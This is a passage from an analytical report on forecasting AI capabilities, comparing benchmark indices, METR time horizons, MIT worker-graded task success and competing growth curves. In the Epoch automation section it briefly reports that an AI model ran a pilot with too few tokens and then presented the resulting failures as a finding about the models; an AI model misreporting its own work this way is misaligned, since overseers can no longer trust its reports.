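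Differences between benchmarks in how much newer models improve scores are harder to interpret. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more inference compute (the computation a model uses while working on an answer) than usual. They measured this compute in tokens and let models submit answers repeatedly. They counted a task as unlocked if a model solved it in at least two separate attempts. The last column below shows their estimate of how strongly a newer model generation raises the chance of unlocking a task.

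| Benchmark | Usual budget and tested budget, in tokens | Average gain from the larger budget | Effect of newer generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 points | 0.63 |
| Hacking challenges | not compared | not compared | 0.49 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 points | 0.25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 points | 0.19 |
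| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.10 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.04 |

The effect on FrontierMath is more than three times that on Humanity's Last Exam, although extra tokens helped equally on both. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so its figure is rough. Even so, a single ability could produce such differences. In Ho and colleagues' equation, a small increase δ in ability raises a score p by about α × p(1 − p) × δ. Models therefore gain about five times as many points on a benchmark where they score 50% as on an equally steep one where they score 5%.

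A single ability scale is also hard to define because scores depend on the token budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets, while newer models generally kept gaining. The difference between generations therefore grows with the number of tokens, and a model's ability has a definite value only at a specified budget. An index built from published scores mixes budgets that differ by a factor of more than 100. Using each model's best score helps only if someone has paid for an expensive test.

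Epoch AI's staff have also tested models on their own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to. A task would be safe to hand over only if a model met 100%. The models did better on clearly defined jobs than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra gave the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

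A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors to both, and found that none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the Epoch index. One organization's tasks are a small sample, but a leading score on the index doesn't guarantee that a model can take over the work of Epoch's staff.

### Why scores rise together

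The strong correlation between benchmarks need not come from a general ability. Developers might be improving many separate skills over the same years. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

Suppose two skills are unrelated except that developers improve both by 0.55 units a year, the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues found for the best models. Each model also deviates from the trend on each skill, independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2 units. The correlation between the two skills is then 0.85 among models released evenly over three years, but only 0.04 among models released in the same three months. A single scale would therefore fit very well over the long run but be nearly useless for choosing between models released at about the same time. This is consistent with Fable and Astra each leading in a different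 field.

Ruan and colleagues' results within model families are the best evidence that the correlation between abilities is more than coincidence. Models in a family share their developer, their recipe and most of their data, and differ mainly in scale. All their scores still improve with compute, so scale itself seems to raise many abilities in pretraining. This is less certain for the later stages of training, where Zhang and colleagues found that the limit for mathematics rose while four others did not change. Those stages have become more important since 2024, so deliberate work on many skills in parallel may explain more of the correlation among current models than among the 77 older ones.

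The cause of the correlation among benchmark scores matters a great deal for takeoff, though it hardly matters for predicting next year's scores. If one general ability drives everything, a developer who trains a model only to do AI research will get a model that can do most other cognitive work with little additional training. If separate efforts drive separate skills, models won't be able to do the work they haven't been trained for until someone collects examples and builds exercises for it. Reaching the midpoints of the curves for those neglected jobs could take much more compute, and correlations among popular benchmarks wouldn't reveal this.

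Developers may also be aiming at the same tests. Hong and colleagues note that some models are trained for a benchmark the way a student crams for the SAT, and that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade. Either would make scores climb together, ahead of performance at work. Zhang and colleagues checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data and found no clear sign that leaks had inflated frontier models' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition. Their check would not detect training on similar problems, which requires no leak.

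The low marks on Epoch's own tasks fit this suspicion but do not prove it. Real work may be harder than benchmarks, in which case it has a high D on the same scale and models will eventually reach it. One sign of this is that Epoch's staff dropped a basic charting task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and they now partly automate that step. A better test would rank many models by index score and by performance on real work, then compare the two rankings, but with six models that comparison is still weak.

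### An axis without units

Compute comes in operations and time in years, but ability has no such unit. Moving the zero point or multiplying the whole scale by a constant does no harm, because a straight line stays straight. Other changes are less innocent. Define A = exp(C) and B = exp(D), and Ho and colleagues' equation becomes

score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

Measuring ability by A instead of C doesn't change the predicted score of any model on any benchmark. But the best models' steady rise of 0.55 units a year in C becomes exponential growth of 73% a year in A. On another scale, the same history would level off. Benchmark results can't show which scale is right, because the predicted results are the same on every scale. A bend in an ability curve, such as the reported acceleration of the Epoch index, therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

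Percentages have a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept, up from 2.5% for the best AI when the test first appeared. Some of that gain came from better software around the models. The gain is 13 percentage points, which leaves most of the projects beyond AI's reach, but in log-odds it is 2.0, the same as going from 50% to 88%. The share of projects at least means something to a client, which is a good reason to define takeoff by the share of tasks AI can do.

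Any rescaling that keeps better models above worse ones preserves the order in which models first pass 50% on different benchmarks, and the dates when they do. If the best model passed 50% on one benchmark in March 2024 and on another in March 2026, the two are 24 months apart on every such scale. The number of OOMs between the models that first passed them also stays the same. In Ho and colleagues' units, those benchmarks might be 1.1 apart, and in the exponential version one would be three times as hard as the other, but neither number adds anything to the dates. Comparing the dates requires holding the passing score and the token budget fixed, since changing either can move a date and even reverse the order.

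Forecasts, however, depend on whether the straight line is drawn in C or in A. Starting from GPT-5's ability of 2.65, the straight line in C reaches a benchmark difficulty of 3.75 in two years. A straight line in A, with the same starting point and current speed, takes about 3.6 years. The main reason to prefer C is that progress on it has so far been close to linear, both over time and against the logarithm of compute. That pattern comes from the past few years of benchmarks, so a forecaster who relies on it has to assume that it will also hold for tasks no model can yet do.

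## Task length and success: software tests against worker evaluations

Task length measures AI ability in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do the task, whereas benchmark scores have no natural unit. Two research groups have plotted AI's success rate against task length. On METR's software tasks, success falls steeply as tasks get longer. On written tasks from across the American labor market, researchers at MIT FutureTech found that it hardly falls. They call the steep pattern a "crashing wave", because a small improvement takes AI from failing to succeeding on a narrow band of tasks, and the flat pattern a "rising tide". A flat curve can mean that AI masters short and long tasks at nearly the same time, so a rising tide does not necessarily imply a slow takeoff.

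### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest task takes 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, or a researcher's estimate for the 21 tasks without a usable time.

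AI agents, which are models with software that lets them run commands, then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, METR fitted

log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

where t is the task's length. The fit supplies two numbers per agent, a slope β and the time horizon h, where the log-odds are zero. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and METR's November 2026 estimate is a doubling every 3.6 months.

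A two-hour horizon means that AI succeeds at about half of METR's two-hour tasks, not half of everything a person does in two hours. METR's tasks need no cooperation with others, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length. The horizon also depends on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve real issues in METR's own code as its maintainers did. The agents' results matched the contractors' times, so a horizon is closer to what a competent newcomer does in that time than to what an experienced employee does.

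### How MIT used workers as judges

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 classified 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET as ones a language model could speed up by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for a written answer. The July 2026 version of the study covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

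Five language models, from a set of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example in at most 700 words. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the five answers without being told that they came from AI, and estimated how long the task would take. The median estimate was 2.75 hours.

Graders scored each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would see it. The study's main definition of success is a score of 7 or more, which means the answer is usable without edits. An 8 means the answer is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across 60,845 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

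The study excludes tasks that are mainly physical and any task that requires opening files, using other software or going back and forth with people. Graders could also reject an example as unrealistic. Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, because graders failed attention checks, rushed, or gave repetitive or contradictory answers. The 60% is therefore a success rate on self-contained writing tasks that looked suitable for AI, and the rate for all cognitive work would presumably be lower.

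### How steeply success falls

In MIT's data, making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which reduces a 60% success rate by 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep.

METR's results imply even steeper slopes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Going from 50% to 80% success adds 1.39 to the log-odds, so the slope for a typical agent is between −1.8 and −2.3 per tenfold increase in task length. Zhao (2026) refitted METR's data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and got slopes equivalent to about −2.5 for o3 and GPT-5. With a slope of −2, a tenfold increase in length would cut a 60% success rate to 17%.

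Pooling many agents into one fit probably explains most of the difference between −1.08 and −2, because averaging curves with different midpoints produces a flatter curve. If agents' horizons were spread evenly from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes, pooling would turn a slope of −2 into about −1.3. Pooling matters much less in MIT's data, where the curves for single models are mostly no steeper than the combined one. METR's single-model slopes are roughly seven to nine times as steep as MIT's.

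The slope at MIT also varies by type of work. These are seven of the 22 job families:

| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Slope per tenfold length | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55.1% | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| Business and financial operations | 5,925 | 55.6% | −0.18 | 0.06 |
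| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | +0.07 | 0.20 |

In half the families, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of those samples are very small. The data for legal tasks, for example, are compatible with any slope from −0.3 to +0.5. The result for healthcare practitioners is more convincing because it is based on more than 5,000 ratings.

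Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount, in log-odds, at every task length. The slope was −0.27 for models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those from 2025. The advantage of larger models shrank as tasks got longer, since their slope was −0.32, against −0.23 for models with at most 100 billion parameters. From the fitted figures, a large model leads a small one by 0.44 log-odds on a ten-minute task and by 0.26 on a 17-hour task. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine short steps. If so, only making models bigger would widen the gap in success between short and long tasks, whereas the mixture of improvements in newer models has kept it about constant.

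METR's data also support a shared slope. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used a later version of the tests, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Using one slope for all the systems gave better predictions than using separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. This check held out tasks rather than newer models, so it is easier than forecasting how newer models will perform.

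Nguyen and Fithian's best fits replaced the straight line with a flexible curve. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### From slopes to years

Suppose that progress adds g to the log-odds of success at every length each year, and that the slope is β per tenfold length. After a year, AI can do tasks 10^(g/|β|) times as long with the same success rate. One doubling of length is 0.301 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so

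doubling time in years = 0.301 × |β| / g

For the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.308 and a gain of 0.411 log-odds a year. The formula then gives a doubling time of 0.23 years, which matches their figure of 2.7 months. Going from 20% to 80% success requires a gain of 2.77 log-odds, which would take about 6.7 years at that rate. The table shows the same calculation for METR, using its recent doubling time and two possible slopes.

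| | MIT | METR, MIT's fitted slope | METR, typical single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope per tenfold length | −0.31 | −1.08 | −2.0 |
| Doubling time | 2.7 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Yearly gain in log-odds | 0.41 | 1.08 | 2.0 |
| Time from 20% to 80% success at one length | 6.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
| Lag between one-hour and ten-hour tasks | 9 months | 12 months | 12 months |

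The last row gives the lag between AI reaching a given success rate on one-hour tasks and reaching it on ten-hour tasks. A tenfold increase in length is 3.3 doublings, so the lag is 3.3 times the doubling time, whatever the slope. The two studies' estimates of this lag are nearly the same, although their estimates of how long AI takes to improve at a single task length differ by a factor of 2.6 to almost 5.

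A flat curve therefore means that success rates rise gradually at each task length, and it is little evidence that AI learns to do short and long tasks at widely separated times. Excluding the shortest and longest 1%, MIT's tasks range from about six minutes to five days. On the fitted curves, AI reaches any given success rate on the five-day tasks only 2.3 years after it does on the six-minute tasks. This resembles the hypothetical world in which every task has a gentle slope and all the midpoints are close together.

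The formula also explains why a short doubling time can be misleading. If the curve is almost flat, a tiny improvement in success greatly increases the length of tasks AI can do at a given success rate. MIT's fit puts the 50% horizon in the third quarter of 2025 at more than 1,000 hours, far longer than almost all the tasks in the data. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5, from the same quarter, was a little over two hours. At 80% success, however, METR's horizon for GPT-5 was the longer one, at 26 minutes compared with less than about five minutes for MIT's. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

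### A constant chance of failure

Why should success fall with length at all? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

P = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if a task were a series of steps that all had to go right and agents seldom recovered from mistakes.

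Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord found that the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one fewer constant. At 99% reliability, the horizon would be a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

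However, the exponential is too steep around its midpoint, where the log-odds of success fall by 3.2 for each tenfold increase in task length, compared with 1.8 to 2.5 for METR's agents. It fits people even worse. METR's human testers succeeded half the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded only 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes, or that the human curve may mix strong and weak testers.

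Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. His formula, P = exp(−(t/s)^κ), lets the rate change during a task. The rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls if κ is lower. The fitted κ was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord's formula fits the data almost the same as METR's logistic does, but its 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Success rates near 50% are therefore a poor guide to when AI will be reliable enough to work unchecked.

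A constant failure rate fits MIT's data poorly. Under that assumption, an agent that succeeds on 60% of 1.5-hour tasks would succeed on 3% of ten-hour tasks, but MIT's curve gives about 54%. Mertens and colleagues offer a model in which the number of critical steps, which must all go right, grows as a power of task length. In this model, a flat curve means either that longer tasks have few extra critical steps, or that luck and unmeasured differences between tasks affect success much more than length does.

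### Tasks of the same length

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can come from even odds on every task or from certain success on half of them. Zhao shows that this ambiguity makes Ord's revised conclusion unsafe. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the other half. Its average success on one-hour tasks is 45%. If its failure rate were the same constant on all tasks, its success on two-hour tasks would be 45% squared, or 20%. The actual average is 36%, because the agent still completes most of the easier tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

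Repeated attempts can distinguish between these possibilities. Two attempts at the same task both succeed 25% of the time if every task has a 50% chance of success, and 50% of the time if AI always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures. If the chance of success depended only on task length, about 60% would be. On METR's tasks, AI usually either can do a task or can't, and tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty.

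Zhao also used repeated attempts to test whether the failure rate falls during a task. No estimate in the main analyses clearly showed a fall, and several recent models showed signs of a rise. But this reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be alone. Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, running a small open model, Qwen3-8B, eight times on each of 100 problems. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. METR's curves therefore do not show whether agents fail more or less often as a task goes on.

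The same ambiguity affects what MIT's flat curve implies for takeoff. Different models answered each example once, so the study lacks repeated attempts by a single model. At one extreme, tasks of the same length are equally hard, and AI's success rate on each one rises gradually. Employers who insist on 95% success would then wait about seven years after AI reaches 50%. But AI would reach that standard on most tasks at around the same time, because only length makes one task harder than another. Given the spread of lengths that graders reported, the share of tasks on which AI meets the standard would rise from 20% to 80% in about ten months.

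At the other extreme, AI switches from failure to success on each task instantly, but at dates scattered by causes other than length. The average curve would look identical, but the share of tasks that AI can do reliably would take 6.7 years to rise from 20% to 80%, eight times as long. The truth is probably between these extremes. The METR tasks on which a model's attempts all succeeded or all failed suggest that, at least for software, much of the gradual rise in average success comes from differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Running each model several times on MIT's examples would narrow the range considerably.

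### Why the curves differ

METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds and that recent models almost always complete, while O\*NET has no tasks this simple. This difference has little effect on the slope, which changed only from −1.08 to −0.99 when Mertens and colleagues dropped METR's shortest tasks.

Noise in the reported durations is harder to dismiss. At MIT, one person guessed how long each task would take, whereas METR timed most of its testers. Random errors in length flatten a curve because they mix short tasks with long ones. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27, which they consider implausible. But their simulation treats the reported durations as true and adds noise to them. If the reports already contain the noise, part of their spread is error, and much smaller errors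 would flatten the slope as much. The middle 80% of reports run from half an hour to 25 hours. For the slope to shrink to a quarter, three-quarters of the variance in log reported length would have to be error, or a median factor of roughly 2.4.

People could easily misjudge a task by that much, especially since METR's contractors and maintainers differed by more. But errors that large would mean that most of the true lengths lie within a sevenfold range, which seems narrow for tasks from nearly every occupation. Graders who failed an attention check produced the same slope as those who passed every check, so carelessness does not seem to be flattening the curve. Noise probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. If it explained everything, the lag between tasks that truly take one hour and ten hours would be 2.6 years instead of nine months.

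The 700-word limit should have made MIT's curve steeper, if anything, because long tasks are more likely to need long answers. It also rarely constrained the answers, since 84% had fewer than 600 words. The way MIT wrote the tasks may matter more. A job that takes 20 hours in an office often involves finding documents, asking colleagues and checking calculations. MIT's examples include the necessary facts and require a page or two of text. If graders estimated the time for the whole job, the model's task was much shorter than its labelled time.

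The lack of tools could also shift the curve in either direction. METR's agents take many actions in a row, and one bad command can ruin everything after it. A model that writes a single answer has fewer chances to go wrong in this way, but it can't test its work and fix it.

Human graders may be more lenient than METR's scoring programs, but leniency alone doesn't explain the flat curve. MIT's slope gets slightly gentler at higher standards, from −0.26 for answers at least as good as an average worker's to −0.21 for better ones. Graders may also miss errors in answers to long, complicated tasks, which could flatten the curve if undetected errors are more common in long tasks. Checking a sample of these answers by using them in real work would test this.

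Mertens and colleagues favor task type as the explanation. METR's problems mostly have definite right answers, while much office work allows many acceptable ones. Subject matter is not the cause, since MIT's computer and mathematical tasks have a slope of only −0.29. Nguyen and Fithian instead read the MIT result as a sign that human working time predicts AI success poorly on these tasks. The fit supports them, since length alone gives a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of R² for yes-or-no outcomes) of just 0.005. If they are right, the flat curve mainly shows that length is the wrong measure of difficulty for office work, and the tasks could still differ widely on a better measure.

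The most likely explanation for the flatness is a combination of self-contained tasks, noisy time estimates and a weak link between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is. Testing the same agents on the full versions of MIT's tasks, with the original files and no word limit, would show how much of the flatness remains.

### MIT's forecast for 2030

Mertens and colleagues extend their fitted trend to predict that by 2030 the best models will complete most of the study's tasks with success rates of 88% to 97%, depending on task length. They predict 85% to 96% for work at least as good as an average employee's, and 78% to 91% for better work. The forecast has been fairly stable as data came in. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) quotes an April version that gave 80% to 95% by 2029, and the July fit implies about 85% to 93% for the start of that year.

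The forecast varies little across task lengths because the curve is flat, but the success rate it predicts depends on much less certain assumptions. The trend for the best models covers little more than a year, from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and the forecast extends it by more than four years. The forecast also assumes that success follows a logistic curve up to 100%. If graders reject some good answers, or some examples have no acceptable answer, scores will level off below that. An alternative S-shaped curve gave similar predictions, but it also rises toward 100%.

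Mertens and colleagues call the forecast an upper bound because developers may find it harder to keep increasing compute and improving algorithms. That label is too confident, since the newest models they studied date from August 2025 and METR's horizons have since grown faster than the long-run trend. If progress on office tasks sped up similarly, models would reach the predicted success rates sooner.

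A 93% success rate would also leave about one answer in 14 unusable. Unless the failures are concentrated in a few kinds of task, someone would have to check every answer.

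## Trends over time: exponential, S-shaped or accelerating

Takeoff speed is measured in calendar time, so many forecasters plot AI performance against release date rather than compute. Release dates are also public, whereas developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. But the resulting trend depends on both how performance responds to inputs and how fast those inputs grow, and either can change without the other.

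A model's success rate on a task has to level off because it can't exceed 100%, but a time horizon or a general ability score has no known maximum. Either one could grow steadily, speed up or flatten out even if the success curve for every task is S-shaped.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of ability. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from mathematics problems and the fourth from WeirdML, a programming benchmark. Three of the curves were a straight line, a line with one bend, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer) and one for all other models. The other five all accelerate, and the fastest, a hyperbola, reaches infinity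 on a definite date.

To imitate real forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest models, at least four or five of them, and used it to predict the later ones. It then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error on models released within six months of the last one in the fit. A curve that bends to follow noise scores badly because the noise doesn't continue.

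Three of the four measures showed acceleration. The pair of lines forecast these three best, with reasoning models making a one-time jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held for four ways of preparing the data. However, several of the accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate lean toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

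The winning pair of lines benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in the summer of 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, that September. The test also omits a pessimistic possibility. The bent line could turn downward, but none of the eight curves levels off toward a ceiling.

A single trend for the whole industry can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger split the Epoch index by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor of about two. If reinforcement learning for reasoning gave each company one such boost, the industry trend may be a series of one-time steps.

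METR's researchers explain Anthropic's acceleration differently. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they concluded that most of the increase probably came from AI's own contribution to research. Both explanations fit the same few data points, but only METR's gives a reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

### METR's changing doubling times

METR's original estimate was that time horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three starting dates:

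| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

One reason the first row barely changes is that METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, the new tasks alone made growth look faster. They lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

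Estimates of the recent pace also depend on when someone makes them. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, and that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 3.5 months multiplies it by about ten. A rough check supports the faster rate. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so reaching 27 hours took 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

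The November rate, about 110 days per doubling, is much faster than the long-run trend but no faster than the rate METR had found for models since 2024, 89 days per doubling. This looks more like a single speedup than continuing acceleration.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. Such an error could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data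 to check this.

The scale may understate the recent speed, because horizons grow easily between 2 and 30 minutes, the range Nguyen and Fithian identified. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour in February 2025. Most of that growth was within the easy range, and all later growth has been beyond it.

Single measurements are a poor basis for revising a forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only weeks after the forecast. In March, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. November's 27-hour estimate came from different tasks, but it is much closer to Cotra's original guess than the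 March post suggested it would be.

These horizons also describe a kind of work that favors the models. METR's November tests included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

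### A forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that had set the frontier up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was June 6, 2025.

Their main model combines two S-curves:

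horizon = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

Here b(t) is the capability of base models released at time t, and r(t) is the contribution of training in reasoning, which is zero for models without such training. Both are logistic curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning can keep the total growing after base models stall. The fitted midpoints are November 2024 for the base curve and June 2026 for the reasoning curve. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

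Ge and colleagues offered this as a plausible alternative and accepted that exponential growth might continue. The single S-curve failed almost at once. It put the inflection point, where a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, around June 2025. METR's best horizons around then were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, which implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours in December, with a wide margin of error, and it published the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper's date.

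The two-curve model's forecast was also too low. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's original 2 hours 18 minutes, they would have reached about ten hours by November 2026. The two-curve forecast was below METR's exponential by then, and the measured figure was 27 hours. The new tasks make the comparison inexact, but a result so far above the forecast does not suggest a plateau.

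The single S-curve had looked like the best fit, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves and METR fitted its line to their logarithms. Squared errors in minutes also give the newest models nearly all the weight, so a curve can have a low error overall while fitting the early years badly. For example, missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% adds over 25 times as much squared error as overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold.

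The idea of multiplying technologies together is more useful than the dates derived from it. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last one. With three equally steep curves, the growth rate falls to about two-thirds of its initial value after the first midpoint, one-third after the second and zero after the third. If horizons double every four months at the start, they later double every six and then every twelve. METR's doubling times instead fell from seven months to less than four. Doubling times can shorten like this only if a new technology arrives partway through, as reasoning did in 2024, and no one can fit that technology's curve before it exists.

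### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects S-curves because growth in time horizons has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

Suppose the best horizon was 30 minutes a year ago and one hour six months ago, and a tester now measures about two hours. Three equally spaced points determine a logistic curve that starts from zero. The table shows how the curve's ceiling depends on the latest measurement.

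| Latest measurement | Ceiling | Forecast for three years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.90 hours | 10 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 1.95 hours | 20 hours | 17.8 hours |
| 2.00 hours | none | 128 hours |

A curve that plateaus at ten hours and one that grows exponentially without limit differ by six minutes. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's original estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, which had a confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes.

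More data from the early years would help very little. If E is the exponential that a logistic curve follows at first and K is its ceiling, the curve's height is

E/(1 + E/K)

When the exponential reaches a twentieth of the S-curve's ceiling, the S-curve is only 5% below it. When the S-curve reaches half its ceiling, it is still only a factor of two, or one doubling, below the exponential. With margins of error like METR's, a forecaster could easily miss the bend until the curve had passed its midpoint.

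The date on which an accelerating curve such as a hyperbola goes to infinity also depends on small differences in the early data, and a six-month forecasting test does little to narrow it down.

### Whether a bend needs a reason

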